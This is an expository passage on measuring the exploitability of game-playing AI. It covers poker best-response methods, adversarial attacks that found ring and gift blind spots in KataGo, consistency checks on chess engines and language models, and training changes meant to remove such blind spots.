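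Kuhn poker has hidden information but is small enough to work out by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player can also check or bet. A player who faces a bet must fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

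Suppose the agent makes every choice with a coin flip. The best response is to bet at every opportunity and to fold only with a jack. It wins the following number of chips per hand:

| Own card | Moving first | Moving second |
|---|---|---|
| King | +1.5 | +1.75 |
| Queen | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Jack | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Average | +1/2 | +5/12 |

That averages 11/24 of a chip, or about 0.46, over both seats. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*, obtained the same figure by checking all 64 deterministic strategies for each seat. They also confirmed that an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand even with perfect play, but this loss is the value of the game and does not count as exploitability.

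Exploitability provides an absolute scale without any outside player. It can't be negative, because an opponent can always secure the value of the game by playing an equilibrium strategy. A score of zero means that no possible opponent can do better than that. Exploitability measures an agent's worst result against all possible opponents, whereas Miconi's global progress measures its average result. An agent with zero exploitability may therefore win less than others. As *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) points out, an equilibrium strategy forgoes the extra gains that a best response would make against a weak opponent.

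Computing an exact best response can require going through the entire game tree. This is easy in Leduc poker, which has 936 situations that a player can tell apart. *StratFormer* (2026) solved this game to an exploitability below one millionth. Researchers have also computed exact best responses in two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. The game has about 10¹⁶⁰ with free bet sizes, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, so researchers have to use approximate best responses in both.

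### Local best response in poker

In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, the top three programs for two-player no-limit hold'em were almost level, with every match between them decided by less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets at the start of a hand. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested two of these programs and two older ones with a method called local best response.

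The method needs access to the program's strategy. It starts by treating all the program's possible hands as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, the method multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. If the program bets 90% of the time with two aces and 10% of the time with a particular weak hand, a bet makes the aces nine times as likely as that weak hand.

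On its own turn, the method estimates how many chips each action will win, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. For a bet of a chips the estimate is

U(a) = f · P + (1 − f) · [w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · (c + a)]

where P is the pot, c is the amount needed to call, f is the probability that the program folds, and w is the probability of winning against the hands with which it doesn't fold. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and there is nothing to call. A bet of 10 makes the program fold 40% of the time and wins 40% of the time otherwise. Its estimated worth is 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · (0.4 · 20 − 0.6 · 10) = 5.2 chips. If checking would win the pot half the time, it is worth 5, so the method bets. It folds if no action has a positive estimate.

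Because local best response only plays legal poker, it can't win more on average than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability. The table shows these winnings in big blinds per hand when local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes. In the last column, it only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

| Program | Betting from the first round | Betting from the third round |
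|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 0.62 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.57 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.76 | 3.76 |
| Act1 2016 | 2.43 | 3.30 |

A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Each of these programs would lose more than four times as much against its worst-case opponent. The programs treated similar hands as identical to keep the game manageable in size, and Lisý and Bowling trace most of the losses to this simplification. Programs that share the simplification would have difficulty exploiting it in one another, which may be why their matches were so close.

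The large difference between the columns comes from the attacker. Against a program that calls every bet, with 200 big blinds at stake, the best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything on the better half of its hands. It wins three quarters of those bets, for an average gain of 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds 50%, even if later cards could still change who is ahead, so it averages only 34 big blinds per hand. When it has to wait until the third round, it averages 49.

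Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that distinguished between all hands but whose strategy covered only a few bet sizes. When local best response used only those sizes, it lost 0.54 big blinds per hand, although an exact best response with the same sizes would have won 0.09. With all 56 sizes, local best response won 2.40 big blinds per hand. A developer who ran only the restricted test could have missed this serious weakness.

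### Learning a best response with search

Local best response relies on judging a poker hand by assuming no further bets, a rule of thumb with no obvious equivalent in Go. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replaced this rule with a value function that the attacker learns.

Freezing the agent turns the game into a one-player problem, because the agent's replies follow fixed probabilities. The attacker trains a network as AlphaZero does, on the results of its games and the visit counts of its search. The search also works as in AlphaZero on the attacker's turns, but on the agent's turns it draws the reply from the agent's policy. In card games, the search calculates the probability of each hidden hand as local best response does, and draws a hand at the start of each search pass.

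Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they could calculate the exact answer. Against random play, it achieved at least 95% of the best possible result in most games. They also tested it in seven small games against better strategies produced by ten rounds of CFR+, a version of counterfactual regret minimization. This algorithm repeatedly plays a game against itself and shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. The method found between 94.9% and 99.9% of these strategies' exact exploitability. Against random play in hold'em with fixed bet sizes, it found 7.96 of a possible 8.80 big blinds, compared with 5.69 for local best response.

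A learned attacker that is accurate in small games may not be accurate in large ones. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot 2016, this general method won 1.26 big blinds per hand. Local best response, a specialised method, had won up to 4.02 against the original after Lisý and Bowling worked out when it should start betting. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned attacker found less than a third of the weakness already demonstrated.

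In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two AlphaZero agents that used 800 search passes per move. The first learned its value function from final game results, and the second from the network's own estimates 25 steps later. The first agent won only 23% of games against the second but seemed less exploitable. The attacker won about 20% of games against the first agent and about 40% against the second.

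They then trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with a single search pass per move and then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 passes. This raised the attacker's win rate to around 90%. From the published curves, Wang and colleagues put the win rate at 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 passes. They estimate that AlphaZero with 800 passes played at a level somewhere between the world's top few hundred players and slightly superhuman.

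To turn these win rates into exploitability, count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and assume that the attacker plays both colours equally often. An attacker that wins a share w of its games proves an exploitability of at least

2w − 1

A win rate of 65% implies an exploitability of at least 0.3, 90% at least 0.8, and the ring adversary's 97.3% at least about 0.95, out of a maximum of 1. The initial attacks' win rates of 20% and 40% give negative lower bounds, which add no information about the exploitability of either AlphaZero agent because exploitability is never below zero. These win rates suggest that the agent trained on final results was harder for this attacker to beat, but the improvement from staged training shows how much the win rate can depend on the attacker.

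### The training procedure used against KataGo

Wang and colleagues independently developed a similar method to attack KataGo. In ordinary self-play, the network learns from both sides' moves. Their adversary learned only from its own moves, because it was meant to exploit KataGo, not imitate it.

During its search, the adversary predicts KataGo's replies with KataGo's policy output. If the policy gives a reply a probability of 80%, the search follows that reply in about 80% of the passes that reach the position, even if the reply is a blunder. Ordinary search would concentrate on the best reply it could find, so it would rarely follow a blunder. The adversary's network has trained only on positions where the adversary is to move, so the search averages values only over those positions and finished games.

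This prediction is exact, apart from some averaging over rotated boards, only if KataGo plays without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. For the final adversary, the simpler prediction worked as well as the full-search version when KataGo used up to 128 visits. The full-search version required too much computation to test with many more.

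The adversary's network started with random weights, which encouraged it to look for unusual strategies. But it would have lost almost every game against a strong opponent, so the first of its 28 training stages used a very early KataGo checkpoint without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later checkpoint. From the eleventh stage on, it faced the strongest network and had to win 75% of its games to advance, while that network's visits rose in steps from 2 to 131,072. The adversary could learn even from lost games, because KataGo's method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board.

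### What a successful or failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, however odd the attacker's methods are. Wang and colleagues also want the results to be non-transitive, meaning that the attacker beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats, as the ring adversary does. They add this condition because anyone could in principle beat KataGo by training a stronger Go program.

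An agent that beats strong human players can still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested agents for competitive Pokémon battles by training an opponent against the highest-rated agent in each of four settings. The opponents started with the weights of an agent trained by imitation, and after 3 million training steps, all four opponents won about 100% of their games. One of the four agents they beat had won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships. Strong human players could also adapt to that agent and beat it after enough games.

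A failed attack is much harder to interpret than a successful one. The agent may be robust, or the attacker may have had too little training, a bad starting point or too few options. The first Go attacks and local best response with restricted bet sizes both failed against agents that other attacks exploited.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* reports that four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks against Ataraxos, a Stratego program, with a bonus for every win or draw. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt and had time to prepare between games, but he won 1 game, drew 4 and lost 15. This is good evidence that an expert can't easily find a weakness in 20 games. But people used KataGo for about three years before anyone exploited the ring error, and a trained attacker can play a million games. Timbers and colleagues' method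 doesn't carry over directly to Stratego, because it has to track the probability of everything the opponent may be hiding, and a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in hold'em.

Even a successful attack gives little evidence of how many weaknesses there are, since the attacker has no incentive to find a second one. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only after blocking the passing trick. The adversary that learned to exploit the rule against passing, and lost to KataGo without that rule, had started from an early KataGo checkpoint instead of random weights. So the starting weights may affect which weakness an attack finds.

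### Attack cost as a measure of progress

Nobody can play Go perfectly, so every Go program must have weaknesses, and measuring how hard they are to exploit is often more informative than showing that they exist. In Leduc poker, for example, Timbers and colleagues compared a strategy that always folds, which has an exploitability of 1, with a strategy from seven rounds of CFR+, which has an exploitability of 1.01. Although the two values are nearly equal, their attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy.

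One can turn this into a measure by fixing a win rate and recording how much computing an attack needs to reach it. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the rule against passing, the ring adversary's win rate grew as follows:

| Training compute, as a share of KataGo's | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94.0% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

If the same attack needed twice as much compute to reach a 94% win rate against a later version, that would be evidence of progress, even though both versions eventually lose. Wang and colleagues found that each percentage point of win rate took more compute against KataGo networks that had trained on ring positions. A win rate reported without the compute used to reach it would not show this difference. It also would not show whether the attacker found an exploit with little compute or trained a better player using more compute than the original.

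The comparison makes sense only if the attacker has the same access to both versions. Local best response requires knowing what the program would do with every possible hand, while Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. An attacker that sees only the moves can train a substitute network to predict them. According to Timbers and colleagues, this weakens the attack, but the result is still a valid lower bound. If an attack wins 90% of games against one version and 30% against the next, the new version may be more robust, or the attacker may have had less information about it.

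The attack procedure, including the network size, starting weights and training stages, also has to stay the same for results to be comparable. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) follows this approach for Solly, a self-play program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The researchers trained small networks with a standard learning algorithm to exploit successive frozen checkpoints. The attackers' winnings fell as Solly's training went on, to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced checkpoints. Solly may have had fewer weaknesses, or its remaining weaknesses may have become too subtle for these attackers to find. A search for better attacks is still necessary to find out how exploitable the latest version is.

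The computation needed to attack an agent can rise without the agent becoming more robust. If the agent searches longer, an attack takes more computation even if it needs no more games, so it helps to report the number of games as well. Finding a weakness can also take far more computation than using it, as Kellin Pelrine's unaided wins against KataGo show.

### Exploitable but still improving

High exploitability at a single point in training doesn't show whether self-play has stopped making progress. Wu, Yu and Yin planned to test whether outside information helps self-play learners that are stuck, so they first needed to find learners that were both exploitable and no longer improving.

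A first pilot ran counterfactual regret minimization on Kuhn poker from eight starting points. A run counted as stuck if its exploitability was at least 0.02 at each of the last three measurements and varied by no more than 0.005 across them. None of the runs met these criteria. Average exploitability fell from 0.016 after 256 updates to 0.004 after 4,096.

A second pilot used a slower learning rule, which left the learners much more exploitable. In one version of Kuhn poker, each learner saw only the result of the strategy it had just played. In the other, it also learned how each alternative would have done on average. The table shows how far the learners' average strategy still was from an equilibrium, in chips per hand:

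| Rounds of training | Result of own play only | Results of all alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| 8,192 | 0.198 | 0.172 |
| 16,384 | 0.156 | 0.112 |

A run counted as stuck if it stayed at 0.04 or above and changed by no more than 0.01 over the three measurements. None of the 16 runs in either version met this standard, and neither did any run in a set of small games built around cycles like rock-paper-scissors. The researchers therefore never started the planned experiment with outside information.

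These learners had a better chance of correcting their mistakes than a Go program does. They stored a separate probability for each option instead of relying on a neural network to generalise, and in the second pilot they chose at random 10% of the time, so they kept encountering every strategy. The pilots therefore don't show how often a larger program gets stuck with a blind spot. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the same attack on several checkpoints and see whether the attack keeps getting harder.

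## Checks that need no opponent: consistency and deeper search

Training an attacker takes a lot of computation, and a failed attack proves little. Other tests need only the program and the rules of the game. Some compare the program's estimates for positions whose true values must agree. Others compare its quick estimate for a position with its estimate after a much longer search.

### Contradictory estimates in chess

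In chess, every piece except the pawn moves the same way in all directions. So if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change its true value. If a program rates such a position +0.4 and its mirror image −0.4, at least one of the two estimates is off by 0.4 or more, although the comparison doesn't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four checks of this kind on Leela Chess Zero:

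- Board symmetries: rotating or reflecting a position without pawns or castling should not change its value.
- Colour swap: if White and Black exchange their entire setups and the turn, the value for the player to move should stay the same.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, the value should be the same before and after it.
- Recommended move: the value should also stay about the same after the move that Leela considers best.

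The forced-move check follows from the equation for the true value, which reduces to V*(s) = −V*(s_a) when there is only one legal move. The recommended-move check also assumes that Leela's choice is a best move, so a large difference means that Leela's evaluation of a position is wrong or that the move is not a best move.

For the symmetry check, Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 artificial positions with the same four pieces on each side. The other three checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. Leela ran 400 search passes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often two estimates that should agree differed by more than a given amount, on the scale from −1 to +1.

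| Check | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 | Over 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0 | 0 |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. The first row isn't directly comparable with the others because it uses artificial positions and gives the largest difference across seven rotated or reflected versions of each.

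In the worst examples, rotating or mirroring the board changed a player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that lets White force checkmate. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, revealing that both the first estimate and the recommendation were wrong.

More search made large differences rarer, but slowly. For recommended moves, differences above 0.25 occurred in 11.2% of positions with one search pass, 0.5% with 100 passes, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200.

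Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that kept the positions with the largest contradictions, recombined and altered them, and repeated this for up to 20 generations. At 1,600 passes, 0.2% to 0.5% of the 50,000 positions in each run had a difference above 0.5, compared with 0.05% in a random sample of the same size.

Programs of similar strength can differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, each set to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network needed to search 81,000 positions to reach that level, and the version with an older, hand-written evaluation needed 4.1 million. After recommended moves, the older version had differences above 0.5 in 0.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the newer one. When the older version was limited to 81,000 positions, its rate rose to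 1.2%, so its consistency came mostly from the longer search.

### Later tests of Stockfish and language models

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) concluded that symmetry checks are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish. They repeated an earlier test that had searched only ten half-moves ahead and had included many randomly generated positions. On the same positions, deeper searches did not remove the contradictions, and colour-swap failures became more common. Results were much better on positions from real games. When Stockfish searched 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from the website Lichess, reflecting the board from left to right caused almost no failures once the test ignored differences below 0.3 pawns.

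Martin and colleagues traced most of the contradictions to the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Reflecting the board changes this order, so the search may examine different lines before it reaches a given depth. When they made the program consider corresponding moves in the same order, most of the differences disappeared. They therefore regard the contradictions as a normal feature of the search.

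In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but after a colour swap it gave Black an advantage of 2.17. Swapping the colours should not change the size of the advantage, so at least one of the scores is wrong. The error may come from the search rather than a blind spot in the value function. Comparing the network's outputs for the two positions without search separates these causes.

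Researchers have also applied these checks to language models, which did not learn chess through self-play. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score chess positions and transformed versions of them. They counted two scores as consistent if they differed by no more than three pawns, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. When 500 pawnless positions were rotated by 180 degrees, the six models were consistent on only 1.6% to 10.6% of them. Left-right reflections were easier, with GPT-5.1 consistent on 73.2%.

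The models seem to fail on rotated positions before they evaluate who is winning. They received each position as a line of text and gave no score for 1,367 of the rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. In 818 of those 1,367 answers, the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true. Five of the six models answered without step-by-step reasoning, and newer models have since appeared, so the results don't show how well current language models would do.

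The study also shows how an average can mislead. On rotated positions, GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference, about 25 pawns, but its average covers 366 pairs. The other models' averages cover only 32 to 104, because those models more often declined to answer or claimed a forced checkmate. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting refusals and extreme scores alongside the average.

### A longer search as referee

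A second kind of test needs only one position and compares the network's immediate evaluation with the result of a longer search. If the network rates the position +0.9 but the same program rates it −0.8 after 100,000 visits, the search has probably found something the network missed. Unlike an endgame table, this test can be used on any position. It can also be wrong, because the search relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and a longer search sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one.

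Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, used longer search to find blunders by Go programs. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone inside territory that one player already controls. For the longer search, they used KataGo with 800 search passes, and they counted an added stone as meaningless if it changed the resulting estimate of the winning chance by at most 10 percentage points.

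They then looked for two kinds of error in the program under test. They counted its value as badly wrong if it was within 15 points of the examiner's before the change and at least 50 points away afterwards. They counted its move as badly wrong if its move in the original position had been sound but its move after the change, according to the examiner, reduced the winning chance by at least 50 points.

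The added stones could fool the examiner too. To reduce this risk, Lan and colleagues made it also consider the best move from the original position, and used that move's result if it was better for the player to move. They could then find errors even when the examiner and the program under test shared a network.

Each game produced about 600,000 altered positions, too many to examine with 800 passes each. The researchers therefore checked the tested program's quick estimate first. If it was still close to the examiner's value for the original position, the added stones had not caused a large error, and the researchers could skip the slow search. This ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

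The table shows the results for KataGo on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself:

| KataGo's search passes | Games with a badly wrong value | Games with a badly wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

The last row corresponds to 11 and 13 games, so each rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but its detailed results give 68%. The percentages count games in which at least one altered position worked, so they are much higher than the rate at which a random meaningless stone would confuse KataGo. At 50 passes, the search for a wrong value tried about 76,000 positions per game on average.

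Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They could confirm every wrong move that a program made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, which tended to be subtler.

The stronger program sometimes had less reliable values. KataGo beat Leela Zero in more than 99% of games when both used 800 search passes. But when Lan and colleagues tested the networks without search, they found value errors of at least 70 points in 94% of games for KataGo and 84% for Leela Zero.

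Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network receives the most recent moves along with the board, so the input implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. They found that the network often chose a wrong move because it relied too much on the most recent move. Averaging its output over two orders of the same moves reduced the attack's success rate against the network without search from 100% to 89%.

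Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer games into these positions. Their examples therefore show that the estimates are wrong, but not that an opponent can exploit the errors. By the definition used here, most of the examples are at best candidates for blind spots. The errors still matter to someone analysing a position they have set up.

### Would these checks have caught the ring error?

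Write e(s) = v(s) − V*(s) for the error in the estimate of position s, and let s′ be a rotated or reflected copy. Since the two true values are equal, they cancel:

v(s) − v(s′) = e(s) − e(s′)

A symmetry check therefore measures only the difference between the errors on the two boards. If the estimate is wrong by 1.9 on both, the position passes. A program that rates every position as even would pass every symmetry check.

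The ring error in Go would probably pass these checks as well, because the rotated position still contains a ring. In the games published by Wang and colleagues, Kellin Pelrine trapped programs as both Black and White and in different parts of the board, so the error can't depend much on colour or orientation. A colour swap in Go must also transfer the points that White receives for moving second, or the true value may change.

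Some programs pass these checks by design. KataGo by default averages its network's output over rotated and reflected boards. An average over all eight orientations is the same for each orientation, even if it is wrong. Training on symmetric copies, as VISA-VIS does, can also make a network more consistent without correcting an error that all the copies share.

The recommended-move check could have detected the ring error, but only at the point in an attack game where KataGo's value estimate collapses. For most of the game, the estimate is as high after KataGo's move as before it, so the two estimates agree. If the one-move equation held in every position through the end of the game, every estimate would be correct. However, a test on scattered positions can easily miss the one where the equation fails.

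Suppose one game in a thousand contains a misjudged ring, a game lasts 250 moves, and the contradiction is visible for one move. A random sample of 400,000 positions would then contain one or two such contradictions, and they would be lost among the many ordinary ones unless someone inspected every large difference.

Lan and colleagues' method might find a ring if a single added stone completed it without changing who was winning. But the examiner would have to confirm that the stone made no difference, and it would tend to misjudge the completed ring in the same way as the program under test. Its own estimate would then change, and it would reject the example. The hint would help if the best original move was the capture itself, because that move would remove the ring. If the capture was still several moves away, it would probably not help.

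Longer search catches some ring errors. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, and a Go expert selected the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. They then gave KataGo more visits:

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

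These games came from an earlier adversary that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against much deeper search. In five positions from its wins against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

One reason is that the final adversary set its traps further ahead. In 25 wins by each version, KataGo's last chance to win came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture against the final adversary, and 6.4 moves before it against the earlier one. A longer search is therefore least reliable as a check against an attacker that has learned to beat longer searches.

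The passing error is much easier to catch this way, because search has to look only one move ahead to correct it. Without search, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% even after the pass that lost it the game. With 32 visits of search, it no longer made that mistake.

Using another Go program as referee may not help, because other programs share the ring error. In the discussion of *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes*, an experienced player writes that all neural-network Go programs of the time badly misjudged the same final ring positions.

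### Choosing positions away from self-play

The program's own games are a convenient source of test positions, but they rarely contain blind spots. The following procedure gives a more varied set:

1. Let the program play one side of a game normally and give the other side to something unlike it, such as a weak program, a person or a simple script. The program then chooses its own moves, so an opponent could really bring about the resulting positions. Wang and colleagues tried a script that played random moves as close to the edge of the board as possible. As White, it won 45% of games against KataGo without search. It did poorly once KataGo was no longer allowed to pass too early, so it would have helped to reveal the passing error but not the ring error.

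2. Add unusual positions from other sources, such as composed problems, amateur games and randomly placed pieces. Then make small edits, for example by connecting two groups or removing a stone. Keep these positions separate from the first set, since an opponent may be unable to force them.

3. Sort the positions by features that a computer can count, and test equal numbers of each kind. In Go, these could include the size of the largest group and whether a group encloses enemy stones. With 50 kinds and 2,000 positions of each, a test of 100,000 positions would include 2,000 enclosing groups, even if they almost never occur in self-play. Counting the same features in recent training games shows which kinds are rare there. The weakness of this step is that someone has to think of the right feature first.

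4. Run the cheap checks on every position, with any averaging over rotated boards switched off. Then run long searches on the positions with the largest contradictions and on a random sample of those that passed. The random sample gives an idea of how many errors the cheap checks miss, though not of errors that the long search shares.

5. Start a genetic search from the worst examples, changing a few pieces at a time. In chess, this found several times as many large contradictions as random sampling.

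6. Settle the most important cases with a solver or endgame table if one covers them. Otherwise, play on from the position many times, giving the supposedly losing side more search and more varied moves. Suppose KataGo rates a ring as safe and its opponent captures it in half of these games. KataGo's 99% estimate is then clearly too high for play against that opponent, and the recorded moves show a person or a deeper search where to look for a forced win.

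## Changing the training to remove blind spots

Developers usually try to remove blind spots by changing which positions the program trains on. They can start training games from unusual positions, or use opponents that steer the program into them. Both have removed particular errors from Go programs, but new opponents trained to exploit these programs have kept finding related ones.

### Starting games from an archive

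Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit keeps an archive of positions to give AlphaZero more variety later in the game. With probability λ, a game starts from the opening position as usual. Otherwise it starts from a position drawn at random from the archive, and the program then plays as AlphaZero does, including a few randomly drawn moves at the start.

Trudeau and Bowling tested four versions, two with archives of positions from the program's games and two with archives of positions that its search had examined, including many that never occurred in a game. In 9×9 Go, the four versions scored 75% to 80% against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64% to 67% at the end. In Connect Four, they scored 59% to 64% at the end.

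To test the value function, Trudeau and Bowling had the trained programs play 500 games against themselves from the opening position. They measured the squared error between each estimate and the final result, which again could be at most 4. To get a result for each searched position, the program played on from it without random moves.

| | Connect Four, visited | Connect Four, searched | 9×9 Go, visited | 9×9 Go, searched |
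|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Archive of all visited positions | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
| Archive of recent visited positions | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Archive of searched positions from the whole run | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| Archive of recent searched positions | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

Go-Exploit had lower errors than AlphaZero even on positions from normal games, the only kind AlphaZero had trained on. One likely reason is that games started from archived positions are shorter, so the same number of training positions comes from more games. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit finished more than 323 games per training step, compared with 147 for AlphaZero. Go-Exploit's games also included more distinct positions, especially late in the game.

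These errors measure how well each program predicts its own results, not how close its estimates are to the true values.

The archive also helps little with very rare positions. It can hold several copies of a position, and each entry is equally likely to be chosen, so a position that makes up one millionth of the archive starts only one in a million of the games that begin from archived positions.

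### Replaying surprising games

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose starting positions by how badly the program misjudged them. After a game that ends at step T with result z, the position at step t receives the score

R(s_t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ_{i=t}^{T} (V(s_i) − z)²

where V(s_i) is the search's value for the move it chose at step i. Tsai and colleagues call this score regret, but it compares the program's estimates with the result of its own game, whereas the regret measured in solved games compares its moves with perfect play.

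The method stores the positions with the highest scores, and half of all training games start from one of them. The probability of choosing a stored position is proportional to the tenth power of its score, so a position with twice the score of another is 1,024 times as likely to be chosen. The search also examines positions that the game never reaches. These have no result, so extra network outputs estimate which of them would have high scores.

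This could help with the toy game's one-in-a-million refutation. When player B finds all three exact moves, the program's estimate for A is nearly +1 but the result is −1. The squared difference is almost 4, so the method would soon return to that line. But the refutation has to occur at least once, because the score stays near zero until then.

With small networks, the method finished 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit on average across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex. By this measure, Go-Exploit's early lead had disappeared. Tsai and colleagues suggest that as training goes on, an archive contains fewer positions that the network can still learn from, so random draws from it become less useful.

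The ratings for Go-Exploit and AlphaZero came from games against an AlphaZero checkpoint from halfway through training, and the ranking changed with the opponent. In Hex, Go-Exploit was rated 38 points below AlphaZero, but it won 89.2% of its games against the outside program MoHex, while AlphaZero won 83.6%.

The method also improved a 9×9 Go network that had nearly stopped improving under earlier training. Further training with the method raised its win rate against a KataGo network of the same size from 69.3% to 78.2%. Ordinary AlphaZero training raised the win rate only to 70.2%, and with Go-Exploit it was 69.2%.

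Tsai and colleagues also report that the average score of stored positions in Go fell from 0.655 when they entered the store to 0.296 before they left it. They take this as evidence that the program corrected its mistakes, but part of the fall would happen even without learning. A position enters the store because one game gave it an unusually high score, and the next game will often give a lower one by chance. Each replay moves the stored score halfway towards the new one. If B misses the refutation in three replays, the score falls to about an eighth of its original value, even though the program still makes the same mistake.

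### Adding known trouble positions to KataGo

Developers who know about an error can start some training games from positions that trigger it. KataGo's developer, David Wu, did this for the encircled-group error. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Wu guessed that such rings arise in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand. If he is right, the added games increased the number of games with rings by at least 80%. Online players then found other versions of the attack, and Wu added positions from those too, bringing the share to a few tenths of a percent.

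KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, at least when it used search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers to test whether the error was gone. The table includes two earlier results from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the attacker's total training, including that of any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of KataGo's.

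| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's win rate | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no added positions | Original ring attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 47% at 4,096 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attacker | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |

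The first row gives 10% where Wang and colleagues gave 14%, because the two papers estimate KataGo's training cost differently.

The retrained attackers used slightly different rings. The one that beat the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the one that beat the May 2024 network made larger, longer rings. Most of their training came before they played against their targets. The attacker in the last row needed only 293 more days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo.

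In the gift attack, the attacker sets up a position, without using a ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. An effectively dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life, and KataGo loses. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

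After Tseng and colleagues reported the gift attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, although the attacker worked mainly against the network it had trained on. As with the ring, the misjudgement existed before anyone learned to exploit it.

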